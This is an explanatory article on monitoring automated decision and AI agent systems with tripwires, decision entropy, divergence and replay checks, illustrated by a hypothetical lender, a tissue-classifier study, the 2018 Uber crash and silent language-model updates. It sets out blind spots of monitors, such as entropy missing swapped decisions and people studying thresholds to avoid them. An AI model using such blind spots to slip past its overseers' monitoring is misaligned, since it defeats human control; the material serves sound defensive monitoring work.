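# Monitoring decision entropy and consistency over time to detect drift or attack in automated decision systems

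## What is a tripwire on an automated decision system?

An automated decision system is software that decides most cases, such as loan applications or card payments, without a human. A tripwire on such a system is a rule, fixed in advance, that raises an alarm when a monitored statistic crosses a threshold. The statistic describes the system's own behaviour, such as the share of applications it approves in a day, how evenly its decisions spread over the available options (their entropy), or how often its predictions are correct. The alarm goes to a person with the authority to investigate and, if necessary, stop the system. Engineers install tripwires because these systems can fail badly while every server is running and every answer looks valid.

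A hypothetical lender with an ordinary set-up uses a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day. A statistical model uses each applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that they will repay. The system approves applications with high estimates, declines those with low ones and refers those in a narrow band between the two to staff. In normal times, it approves 70% of applications, declines 20% and refers 10%.

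### Failing without an error message

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and trade sources, uses the term "silent failures" for faults that cause no explicit software error but still hurt users or the organisation. The lender is vulnerable to at least four such failures.

The lender's applicants may change. If it joins a price-comparison site, a third of applications might within a week come from people in their twenties with almost no credit history, who barely appeared in the model's training data. A data feed may break. If the payroll company that supplies income figures for a third of applicants switches from annual to monthly amounts, someone earning £48,000 will appear in the records with £4,000. The field is still filled with a positive number, so it passes every validity check. The model itself may change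 without notice, for instance if the lender buys a credit score from a vendor that installs a new version. Brokers may also work out which answers win approval and coach their clients to give them.

In all four cases the lender's ordinary software monitoring, which covers response times, error rates and uptime, has nothing to report.

### One alarm, from log to reviewer

A tripwire monitors the decision stream, which is the sequence of decisions the system makes over time, along with whatever the lender logs about each one. Here the log records each decision with its time, inputs, model version and estimated probability of repayment. The lender has set aside sixty ordinary days from this log as its baseline, the record of normal behaviour against which it compares new behaviour. It computes a statistic over a window, which is a batch of recent decisions. In this case the window is one day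 and the statistic is the number of approvals. The thresholds are 650 and 750, and a count outside that range raises an alarm.

On a Tuesday the payroll company switches to monthly amounts. By midnight the system has made 560 approvals, 330 declines and 110 referrals. Because approvals are below 650, the monitoring software alerts the credit-risk analyst on duty, but the alert doesn't include the cause. The analyst compares the day's inputs with the baseline, sees that incomes from one supplier have dropped to a twelfth of their usual size, and calls the supplier. In the meantime she stops the system from issuing declines and sends those applications to staff. This last step is escalation, the transfer of a decision, or of control over the system, to a human.

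Naveed and colleagues divide the path into six stages: Define, Observe, Detect, Notify, Analyze and Respond. They separate detection from analysis because detecting a shift doesn't establish its cause or consequences. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper from operations research, calls for each monitored signal to have a pre-specified action and a clearly assigned owner for the escalation. If the lender had put nobody on duty, the figure of 560 would have appeared on a dashboard without anyone acting on it.

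### Why referring uncertain cases is not enough

A tripwire does a different job from the lender's existing referral rule, which sends about 100 applications a day to staff. The referral rule applies to one application at a time and depends on how uncertain the model's estimate is for that applicant. On the Tuesday of the broken feed, few of the faulty estimates were uncertain enough to be referred. An income of £4,000 produces an estimate well below the referral band, so the system declined those applicants outright and referrals barely rose. The fault was visible only in the day's total number of declines, which was 130 higher than usual.

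A tripwire cannot identify which of the 330 declined applicants deserved a loan. Even on a day with exactly 700 approvals, the system may have treated dozens of individuals wrongly, so the lender needs both a tripwire and checks on individual decisions.

The two can also trigger each other. Dai and colleagues discuss systems in which a generative model proposes a plan, such as a delivery route, and a second program repairs the plan if it breaks a hard constraint. They propose logging every repair and treating repeated repairs as a warning, which can lead to tighter limits on the system or review by a person. For the lender, one referral is routine, but 180 in a day would justify an alarm.

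### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the right answers or in the system itself that makes past performance a poor guide. For the first two there is a standard classification. Write X for what the lender records about an applicant and Y for whether that applicant would repay. The joint probability of the two splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

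*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track students' learning, sorts shifts by which of these factors moves.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, so the mix of inputs is different but the right answer for any given input is the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. The lender's influx of young applicants from the comparison site is another example. The approval count will probably change, but whether the decisions have got worse depends on how well the model handles people it had little data on.

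Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), meaning a change in which answer is right for a given input. For example, after interest rates rise, borrowers with the same income and debts as last year's may default more often. If the applications look the same as before, the system still approves 700, declines 200 and refers 100, so a tripwire on the mix of decisions cannot detect the change. Detecting it requires repayment records, which arrive months later. That delay may partly explain why Naveed and colleagues found only two sources that monitor concept drift, fewer than for any other property they counted.

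Class-prior shift occurs when P(Y), the frequency of each right answer, changes but P(X | Y), the mix of cases with each answer, does not. Suppose a rival lender tightens its rules and the people it turns away apply here instead. The share of applicants who would default rises from 10% to 20%, but they look just like earlier defaulters. By Bayes' rule, every applicant's odds of default then rise by a factor of 2.25, so an applicant whose risk was 5% now has a risk of nearly 11%. The model still ranks applicants in the right order, but it underestimates their risk of default and its cut-offs are in the wrong place.

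Measured accuracy also changes, which can mislead. If the model correctly identifies 60% of would-be defaulters and 90% of would-be repayers, the same change in the applicants lowers its overall accuracy from 87% to 84%, even though its accuracy within each group is unchanged. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes the general point that drift detectors based on accuracy or error rates can raise an alarm when only the class proportions have changed.

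These categories overlap and don't cover every case. In the class-prior example, P(Y | X) changed too, since the applicant's risk doubled. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) notes that usage differs between authors, and adds another category, dataset shift, for changes in both P(X) and P(Y | X). The broken payroll feed belongs there, because recorded incomes fell and a recorded £4,000 no longer meant what it had the week before. The vendor's Sunday-night update fits none of the categories, because it changed the system but not the applicants or their prospects. It is still drift for the lender, because last month's results no longer predict next month's.

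The speed of drift matters as well as its kind. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial data streams for testing, distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single time step; incremental drift, which is a slight change at every step; and recurrent drift, in which an old pattern returns. The payroll fault is abrupt. Wage inflation is incremental because it slowly makes every income threshold in the model out of date. Christmas borrowing is recurrent, and a lender whose baseline covers only September and October will get an alarm about it every December.

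### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing relevant has changed. A missed change is a real change that raises no alarm. Detection delay is the time, or the number of decisions, between a change and the alarm for it.

The lender's thresholds show the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting real changes quickly. Even when nothing changes, the daily number of approvals varies by chance, typically by about 15 either side of 700. If applicants are independent of one another, the count falls outside 650 to 750, causing a false alarm, on roughly one normal day in 2,000. If the true approval rate slips from 70% to 67%, the chance of an alarm on any one day is only about 8%, and the average wait for one is about twelve days. If the rate recovers after a week, the odds are slightly better than even that no alarm sounds.

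If the lender tightened the thresholds to 690 and 710, it would catch the same slip on the first day about nine times in ten. But it would also get an alarm on nearly half of all normal days, and the analyst would soon stop reading the alarms.

A longer window makes small changes easier to detect but delays the alarm. Over a week's 7,000 decisions, chance moves the approval rate by only about half a percentage point, so a three-point drop stands out clearly and false alarms can stay rare. However, a fault as severe as the payroll one would do several more days of damage before the weekly figure was complete. A statistic that responds more sharply to the fault in question can reduce missed faults, false alarms and delay all at once. With the statistic fixed, though, the lender is mostly choosing which kind of error to accept. Dai and colleagues add a fourth quantity to this trade-off, the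 workload of the people who review the alarms.

### From telephone factories to deployed AI

Manufacturers faced this problem a century ago. Around 1920 Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, learned that adjusting a process after every departure from its average could make the product more variable. Yet a large departure, or a string of values on one side of the average, might mean real trouble. The company gave the problem to Walter Shewhart, one of its physicists. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), he devised the control chart in 1924. It is a graph of repeated measurements in order of time, with a centre line at the average and a limit on either side. A point outside the limits calls for a search for the cause. Statistical practice of the day pooled measurements without regard to their order,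 which can conceal a trend. At the lender, for example, a quarterly approval rate of 70% could hide a steady slide from 74% to 66%.

Shewhart (1931) set out the reasoning in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*. Nobody can write the letter *a* exactly the same way twice, but one person's *a*s vary within a range that distinguishes them from another person's. A controlled process also varies, but past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary. Results outside those limits show that the routine "has broken down". Shewhart separated chance causes, which belong to the process, from assignable causes, which someone can find and remove. He set the limits three standard deviations from the centre because experience in many industries had shown that this roughly balanced the costs of missed problems and false alarms.

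The lender's daily count with its two thresholds is almost the same as one of Shewhart's charts. But a factory can measure a part within minutes of making it, while the lender doesn't learn whether a loan was sound for months, so it has to monitor its decisions instead of their results. Unlike telephone parts, people can also study the thresholds and try to avoid crossing them.

Deployed AI has no equivalent of Shewhart's three-sigma limits, which became standard practice in American industry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". Practitioners said that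 trusted standards were lacking, and asked how to set baselines and thresholds for deviation from them. Drift was hard to detect, and true outcomes often came late, were too expensive to obtain or never came. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". These findings come from workshop remarks and excerpts from papers, gathered mainly with generative AI in mind. The report does not measure how common each difficulty is, but a lender setting up its first tripwire would face all of them.

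The review by Naveed and colleagues, from November 2026, found little published evidence on whether monitors work in live production. Of its 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 offer no formal evaluation (most of them vendors' websites), 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine report evaluations in live production. The review also found that software mostly handles detection and alerting, while people still do much of the configuring and investigating. Fifteen sources reported trouble with thresholds and the quality of alerts, 31 reported difficulty in tracing a problem to the component that caused it, and 30 reported missing skills or unclear responsibility for monitoring.

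## What does the entropy of a system's decisions measure?

Entropy is a number that shows how evenly probability spreads over a set of options. The American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 as a measure of unpredictability. For K options with probabilities p1 to pK, the formula is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + … + pK log2 pK)

The "surprise" of an outcome with probability p is −log2 p, measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. An outcome that is certain has 0 bits of surprise, the result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and an outcome with a one-in-ten chance has 3.32 bits. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

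For the lender's usual 70/20/10 mix of approvals, declines and referrals,

H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits

The entropy would be zero if the system approved everyone, and 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options, if it approved, declined and referred equal numbers of people. On the Tuesday of the broken payroll feed, with 560 approvals, 330 declines and 110 referrals, entropy rose to 1.35 bits because the extra declines made the mix more even.

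This calculation treats a day's decisions as one distribution. Engineers also apply the formula to a model's estimate for a single case, to the steps an AI agent takes and to the results of repeated runs. All of these measures are called entropy, but one can rise without another rising.

### Uncertain cases and varied decisions

Predictive entropy measures the uncertainty of a model's prediction for one case, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible outcomes. For the lender's model, the outcomes are repayment and default. An applicant with a 95% estimated chance of repaying has a predictive entropy of 0.29 bits, and one with a 60% chance has 0.97 bits. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) monitors the average predictive entropy over a recent window minus the average over a reference window. A positive difference means that the model's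 predictions have become less certain on average.

Decision-mix entropy ignores those estimates and uses only what the system decided. It is the 1.16 bits of the lender's normal day.

Average predictive entropy and decision-mix entropy can move in opposite directions. Suppose the credit-history feed goes blank and the model fills the gaps with average values. Estimates that used to range widely now cluster around 60%, inside the referral band, and the system refers 900 of the day's 1,000 applicants, approving 50 and declining 50. The model is less certain about most applicants, so average predictive entropy rises. But most applicants now get the same decision, so decision-mix entropy falls from 1.16 bits to 0.57.

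The payroll fault could change the mix of decisions without changing predictive entropy. When an applicant's estimated chance of repayment dropped from 95% to 5%, the entropy stayed at 0.29 bits, because the model now gave default the same 95% probability it had given repayment. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for language models that choose from fixed lists of options. A test on the mix of predicted answers caught class-prior shifts that monitors of the model's confidence missed.

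*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) uses both quantities to adapt image classifiers to new data. Its method aims for outputs that are "individually certain and globally diverse", which means low entropy for each image and high entropy for the average output over all images. The paper averages the model's probabilities, whereas the lender counts final decisions. The entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs is called mutual information, and here it measures how much the answer depends on the case.

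Suppose a model gives two applicants estimates of 95% and 5%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each estimate has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the gap is 0.71 bits. If the model instead gives both applicants 95%, it is just as confident, but the average also has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The gap is then zero because the model's answer no longer depends on the applicant.

### Collapse onto one answer

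Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that treating high entropy as a sign of danger and low entropy as a sign of health can be badly misleading. They tested Tent, which updates a model during use by reducing its predictive entropy, on sorting tissue images from five hospitals into normal and tumour. In the two cases below, they trained the model on images from Hospital 2 and let Tent adapt it to another hospital, where about half of the images showed tumours.

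Adapting the model with Tent worked at Hospital 4. The share of images the model called normal fell from 62.8% to 52.4%, so decision-mix entropy rose from 0.95 bits to almost 1. At Hospital 5 the share rose from 85% to 100%, so decision-mix entropy fell from 0.61 bits to zero and the model missed every tumour. Tent adapts a model by lowering its predictive entropy, so a monitor that counted lower predictive entropy as an improvement would have passed both adaptations.

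The problem didn't show up in average accuracy either. For one of the two network types tested, Tent slightly raised mean accuracy over all pairs of hospitals, from 87.4% to 87.9%, but the adapted model did no better than chance on a substantial fraction of the pairs.

Nielen and colleagues trace the collapse to a skew that existed before Tent changed the model. Differences between the hospitals had moved many tumour images to the "normal" side of the model's boundary, and Tent then increased the model's confidence in those wrong answers. A monitor set for an even mix could therefore have raised an alarm at 85%, before the adaptation began. But without some correct diagnoses to check against, it couldn't have distinguished this fault from a hospital that had fewer tumours.

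A classifier can minimise its predictive entropy by giving the same answer to every input with full confidence, as Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) point out in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, which develops a betting-style test on entropy.

An entropy alarm therefore needs both an upper and a lower threshold. An upper limit of 1.25 bits would catch the lender's payroll fault at 1.35 bits but miss the day of mass referrals at 0.57. A change in either direction can also have a harmless cause. A rise may mean that the model has become erratic or that the applicants have become more varied. A fall may mean that the system is stuck on a default answer, that someone has tampered with it, or that a marketing campaign has attracted many very similar, creditworthy applicants.

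Whether an error raises or lowers the entropy also depends on the starting mix of decisions. Hospital 4's true mix was almost even, so any large error in the balance of answers there would lower the entropy. A fraud filter that blocks 1% of payments has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and a fault that makes it block 10% would raise it to 0.47 bits.

### When approvals and declines trade places

Suppose a vendor reverses the scale of its credit score, so that high numbers now mean high risk, but the lender's system still treats them as low risk. The next day it approves 20% of applications, declines 70% and refers 10%. This is a severe failure, but the decision-mix entropy is still 1.16 bits because the formula adds the same three terms in a different order.

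If the change came gradually, entropy would rise to 1.37 bits when approvals and declines were equal at 45% each, then fall back to 1.16. A monitor could detect the gradual change halfway through but would miss a sudden switch.

An exact swap is rare, but entropy can stay the same without one. A day with 60% approvals, 36% declines and 4% referrals also has an entropy of 1.16 bits, even though declines have nearly doubled and referrals have fallen by more than half.

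The Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids this blind spot by comparing each share with its own baseline. For a new mix P, with shares p1 to pK, and a baseline mix Q, with shares q1 to qK, it is

D(P‖Q) = p1 log2(p1/q1) + p2 log2(p2/q2) + … + pK log2(pK/qK)

The divergence is zero when the two mixes are identical and positive otherwise. For the swapped day it is

0.2 × log2(0.2/0.7) + 0.7 × log2(0.7/0.2) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.90 bits

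The divergence is 0.12 bits for the 60/36/4 day and 0.07 bits for the payroll Tuesday. Even 0.07 bits is well above normal variation. With 1,000 decisions a day, chance alone would push the divergence above 0.011 bits on only about one normal day in 2,000.

Liang and colleagues rewrite the entropy of a mix as log2 K minus the mix's divergence from a perfectly even one. Entropy therefore compares the lender's decisions with an even three-way split, which the lender has never had and doesn't want. It can't distinguish the normal day from the swapped day because both diverge from that split by 0.43 bits.

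For a system with a trustworthy baseline and a fixed list of possible decisions, the divergence from that baseline is a better alarm statistic than entropy. Any departure from the baseline raises it, so it needs only an upper threshold. Entropy is still worth logging because it shows whether decisions have become more scattered or more concentrated, which the divergence doesn't. Entropy can also be used before a baseline exists, or to compare how concentrated decisions are in two systems with different sets of options.

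D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, so the lender has to choose which mix is the baseline and keep to it. The divergence is also infinite if the system makes a decision that never occurred in the baseline, such as the first offer of a smaller loan after the lender adds that as a fourth outcome. An alarm may be right in that case, but most monitors would need a small minimum value for each baseline share to keep the divergence finite.

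### Steering entropy

The term "behavioural entropy" has an older, different meaning in research on human drivers, where it describes how unpredictably a person steers. *Development of a Steering Entropy Method for Evaluating Driver Workload* (Nakayama, Futami and colleagues, 1999) introduced the measure to estimate how much an extra activity burdens a driver. The method predicts each position of the steering wheel from the preceding ones and records the error. A driver who looks away, drifts and then corrects sharply produces more large errors, which widens the distribution of errors and raises its entropy.

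Boer's *Behavioral Entropy as a Measure of Driving Performance* reports the average steering entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, of four people in a driving simulator. It was 0.471 when they only drove, 0.685 when they also picked a given sum out of the loose change in the console, and 0.469 when they also answered simple questions aloud.

The original steering entropy method took its error categories from a driver's baseline but computed entropy only from the new errors. *Steering Entropy Revisited* (Boer, Rakauskas and colleagues, 2005) instead scored each new error by how improbable it had been in the baseline. The average of those scores is the cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of the new distribution plus its divergence from the baseline. For the lender's decisions, the cross-entropy would be 2.06 bits on the swapped day, against 1.16 on a normal day. To handle events with no precedent,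 the paper gave every category a baseline probability of at least 0.001.

In data from twelve drivers, the revised method distinguished hands-free phone conversation from ordinary driving (p = 0.009), while the variance of the steering angle did not (p = 0.85). The comparison somewhat favors the new method because Boer and colleagues chose its settings using the same twelve drivers, and they changed the sampling rate and the prediction formula as well as the scoring.

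Unsafe driving can also lower entropy. Dawson, Cosman and colleagues, in *The Relationship Between Driving Behavior and Entropy*, had an expert driver steer a simulator normally, with wide swerves, and with a rigid grip broken by sudden jerks. The rigid, jerky style lowered steering entropy by 0.14 on average. They explain that safe driving involves constant small adjustments, whereas a driver who grips the wheel may hold it still for several seconds. Curved stretches of road raised entropy by 0.21, so the road affected the reading more than the unsafe technique did. Similarly, the lender's monitor could respond more to the day of the week than to a broken feed.

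### Errors from small windows

All the lender's figures so far treat the day's shares as if they were exact. In practice a monitor counts the decisions in a window and puts the observed shares into the formula, and chance moves those shares about. Chen, Grabchak and colleagues (2018), in *Normal Laws for Two Entropy Estimators on Infinite Alphabets*, set out the standard results for this "plug-in" estimate. In bits, for n independent decisions, its standard error is approximately

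√[(p1 (log2 p1)² + … + pK (log2 pK)² − H²) / n]

For the lender's normal mix, the standard error is about 1.01/√n, or about 0.10 bits for a window of 100 decisions. The payroll fault raised entropy by 0.19 bits, which is less than two standard errors at that window size and could easily be mistaken for chance. Over the full day's 1,000 decisions, the standard error is 0.03 bits, so the same rise is about six standard errors. Even then, the number of approvals was a clearer signal, since 560 is almost ten standard deviations below 700.

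The estimate is also too low on average, by about

(K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

Entropy measured from a small window of decisions tends to be too low. In a window with a single decision, it is always zero, however varied the system's decisions are over time. Larger windows underestimate entropy less, but chance still tends to make the observed shares a little more uneven than the true ones, and rare options may not appear at all. With three possible decisions and a window of 100, the shortfall is only 0.014 bits, which the lender can ignore.

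Small samples understate entropy, and this error can't be ignored when there are many options. For a software agent with 50 tools, a window of 100 tool calls understates entropy by roughly 0.35 bits, and a window of 1,000 calls by only 0.035. If the agent is busy on weekdays and quiet on Sundays, a monitor that computes entropy once a day will show a drop every Sunday even when the agent's pattern of tool use hasn't changed. Windows with a fixed number of calls avoid this false signal.

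The Miller–Madow correction, a common fix, offsets the bias by adding an amount based on the number of options that appeared in the window. It helps, but Paninski (2003) found that for some sample sizes a corrected estimate is still likely to be biased, and that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error of the most common estimates.

The standard-error formula also fails for a perfectly even mix of decisions, where it gives zero. Entropy is already at its maximum there, so sampling error can only lower the estimate, and the errors follow a lopsided distribution instead of a bell curve. A monitor on a balanced yes-or-no classifier, such as the tumour model, would need thresholds that allow for this.

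### The actions of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in steps and can call on tools such as a search engine or a code runner. It makes many small decisions for each final result, so there are more distributions to measure. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, defines a set of them, all computed from the agent's trace, the ordered log of its steps:

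- **Action entropy** is the spread of steps over the types of action, such as searching, reading or answering.
- **Tool entropy** is the same calculation restricted to tool calls.
- **Trajectory entropy** is the spread over complete sequences of steps, with each different sequence counted as one option.
- **Outcome entropy** is the spread of final results over repeated runs.

The framework adds information gain, which is how much gathering evidence reduces the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the possible answers. Arigbabu makes this measure optional because many agents don't produce usable probabilities for their beliefs.

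An agent that always searches, reads and then answers has an action entropy of 1.58 bits, because it uses three types of action equally often, and a trajectory entropy of zero, because it always takes the same path. Action entropy doesn't depend on order, so a coding agent that tests a program before releasing it has the same action entropy as one that releases it first and then tests it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has separate measures for whether an agent uses the same types of action from run to run and whether it uses them in the same order. Trajectory entropy wouldn't reveal the second agent's mistake either if it released first every time, because a path that never varies has zero entropy. Outcome entropy has the same weakness, because it is zero both for an agent that always fails and for one that always succeeds.

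Arigbabu first tried the measures on 72 synthetic runs, three for each of four agent designs on each of six tasks. The tasks covered factual questions, reasoning over several facts, and coding.

| Agent design | Success rate | Steps per run | Action entropy (bits) | Trajectory entropy (bits) | Tool entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 38.9% | 2.00 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.218 |
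| Can search | 72.2% | 3.22 | 1.780 | 1.528 | 0.000 | 0.424 |
| Can search and run code | 61.1% | 4.11 | 2.248 | 1.891 | 0.722 | 0.326 |
| Plans, then executes | 77.8% | 4.89 | 2.795 | 1.802 | 0.811 | 0.430 |

The results match the definitions. The agent that answers directly takes the same two steps every time, so its action entropy is exactly 1 bit and its trajectory entropy is zero. Arigbabu wrote the behaviour into these traces, so the exercise checks that the measures give sensible values for known patterns. It included no drift or attack.

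The table does not support treating entropy as a measure of performance. The two designs with the most varied paths succeeded in 61% and 78% of runs, and the 0.09-bit difference between their trajectory entropies is too small to mean much. Each design must have followed at least four different paths, since three could give no more than 1.58 bits. For four paths and 18 runs, the bias formula gives a shortfall of about 0.12 bits, which is larger than the difference between the two designs.

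Arigbabu writes that a shift in entropy helps show where behaviour changed, "not whether the behavior is globally optimal", and that high or low values can be good or bad depending on the task. One suggested use is an alert that would prompt someone to read the trace when tool entropy suddenly rises on a type of task for which the agent has always used a single search tool.

Arigbabu then built an agent that writes study plans and measured six real runs of it in two software frameworks, LangChain with an OpenAI model and Google's Agent Development Kit with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each version handled the same three requests once, and all six runs passed an automatic check for required sections and terms. The two versions had identical action entropy (2.322 bits), tool entropy (2.000 bits) and trajectory entropy (0 bits). Their information gain differed slightly, at 0.967 bits for LangChain and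 1.016 bits for Google's kit.

The figures are identical because of how the runs were logged. The software recorded every run as the same five planning steps, and five equally common steps always give an entropy of log2 5, or 2.322 bits, whichever model is used. The choice of what counts as a step matters as much in live monitoring. If an update to the logging software split "search" into "web search" and "document search", an agent that used both would show higher action entropy even though its behaviour had not changed.

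## What does it mean for decisions to be consistent over time?

Temporal consistency is the degree to which a system treats the same or closely related cases alike at different times. Suppose the lender's system began deciding at random, approving 70% of applicants, declining 20% and referring 10%. Decision-mix entropy would stay at 1.16 bits and the divergence from the baseline would stay near zero, because both depend only on the totals. Temporal consistency would fall sharply, because if the lender ran yesterday's applications again, only 54% of them would get the same decision (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²).

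"Consistency" covers at least four comparisons. A monitor can compare successive views of one object, replay a stored case, alter a case in a way that should not affect the decision, or check whether the rule linking inputs to decisions has changed between two periods. These comparisons detect different faults. For example, replaying last month's applications would not reveal a payroll feed that has since broken, because the stored copies contain the correct incomes.

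### Successive views of the same object

A self-driving car's sensors detect the same object many times a second, so the software's label for it should rarely change. The flip rate is the number of label changes divided by the number of consecutive pairs of readings. If ten readings give vehicle, vehicle, other, vehicle, other, other, bicycle, bicycle, other, bicycle, the label changes in six of the nine pairs, so the flip rate is 67%. The agreement rate is the share of pairs in which the label stays the same, here 33%. The lender could run the same check on people who apply twice in a month. On the Tuesday of the payroll fault, its system would have declined many people it had approved the week before.

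Labels kept changing in this way before a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of objects with its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

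| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
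| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

None of these predicted paths crossed the road. A steady label alone would not have corrected them, because when the label held for two readings, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software still predicted travel along the left lane. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The flickering label was still a usable warning. By 2.6 seconds before impact, it had changed at least five times. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 50 metres from the point of impact at that moment, and braking within the system's own limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres. Whether a rule to brake when the label keeps changing would have been practical depends on how often labels also flicker around harmless objects, because the car would brake unnecessarily each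 time.

Uber had already faced that problem with emergency braking. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have taken harder braking than its limits allowed. It then began "action suppression", a one-second pause that held back braking while the software rechecked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software also planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

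Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so braking from 1.2 seconds before the collision would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. The looser limit that Uber adopted later would have cut it to a little over 20 mph. The earlier four seconds of unstable labels and wrong paths did more harm than the pause. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

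After the crash, Uber removed the pause and made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. In the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber stated that false alarms had not increased, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. Uber also ran the crash's sensor data through newer software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That simulation included other changes, so it doesn't show how much keeping the past positions helped.

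### Replaying a stored case

Replaying a stored case keeps the input fixed, so any difference in the result must come from the system. The lender's statistical model always gives the same estimate for the same application, so if the lender replays 200 stored applications every night, the agreement rate should be 100%. If 12 decisions change after the credit-score vendor's Sunday update, agreement falls to 94%. Even one unexplained change would justify a call to the vendor.

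Companies that rent a language model over the internet need replay more, because the provider can change the model without telling them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes silent provider updates as failures that error-rate monitoring won't catch, and estimates that they take between a day and several weeks to detect. But replay is also harder for these companies, because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its estimated probabilities, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

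The agreement rate can therefore mislead. Suppose a model answers a stored question "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. Two answers from this unchanged model agree only 52% of the time. If an update moves the split to 90/10, an old answer and a new one agree 58% of the time, so agreement goes up even though the model has changed.

A better statistic here is the total-variation distance, which compares the shares of each answer. For old shares p1 to pK and new shares q1 to qK, it is

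TV = ½ (|p1 − q1| + … + |pK − qK|)

It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. In the example it is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

Randomness produces some difference between dates even when nothing has changed, and this level of difference is called the noise floor. With 50 answers from each date and a true split of 60/40 on both, the measured distance averages about 0.08 and exceeds 0.19 roughly one time in 20. A reading of 0.3 would be strong evidence of a change, but a reading of 0.1 could easily be chance. Collecting four times as many answers halves the noise floor.

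Engineers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable token. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds off. In the test it describes, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different completions with standard software, but only one after engineers made the calculations independent of batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors also alter the answers. The noise floor can therefore rise simply because a provider is busy or moves customers to different machines.

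### Detecting silent changes to language models

One way to tell a real change from random variation is to collect many answers. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a standard test to check whether large samples of text, generated from the same prompts on different dates, share a distribution. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests for each check. They convert the answers to vectors and measure the distance between the new set and a baseline set. They then pool the two sets, split them at random many times, and count how often the distance is at least as large. If it rarely is, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

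In controlled tests, the monitor detected every change to the model family, the model version, the software that ran the model or the numerical precision of its weights at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, because that change barely altered the answers.

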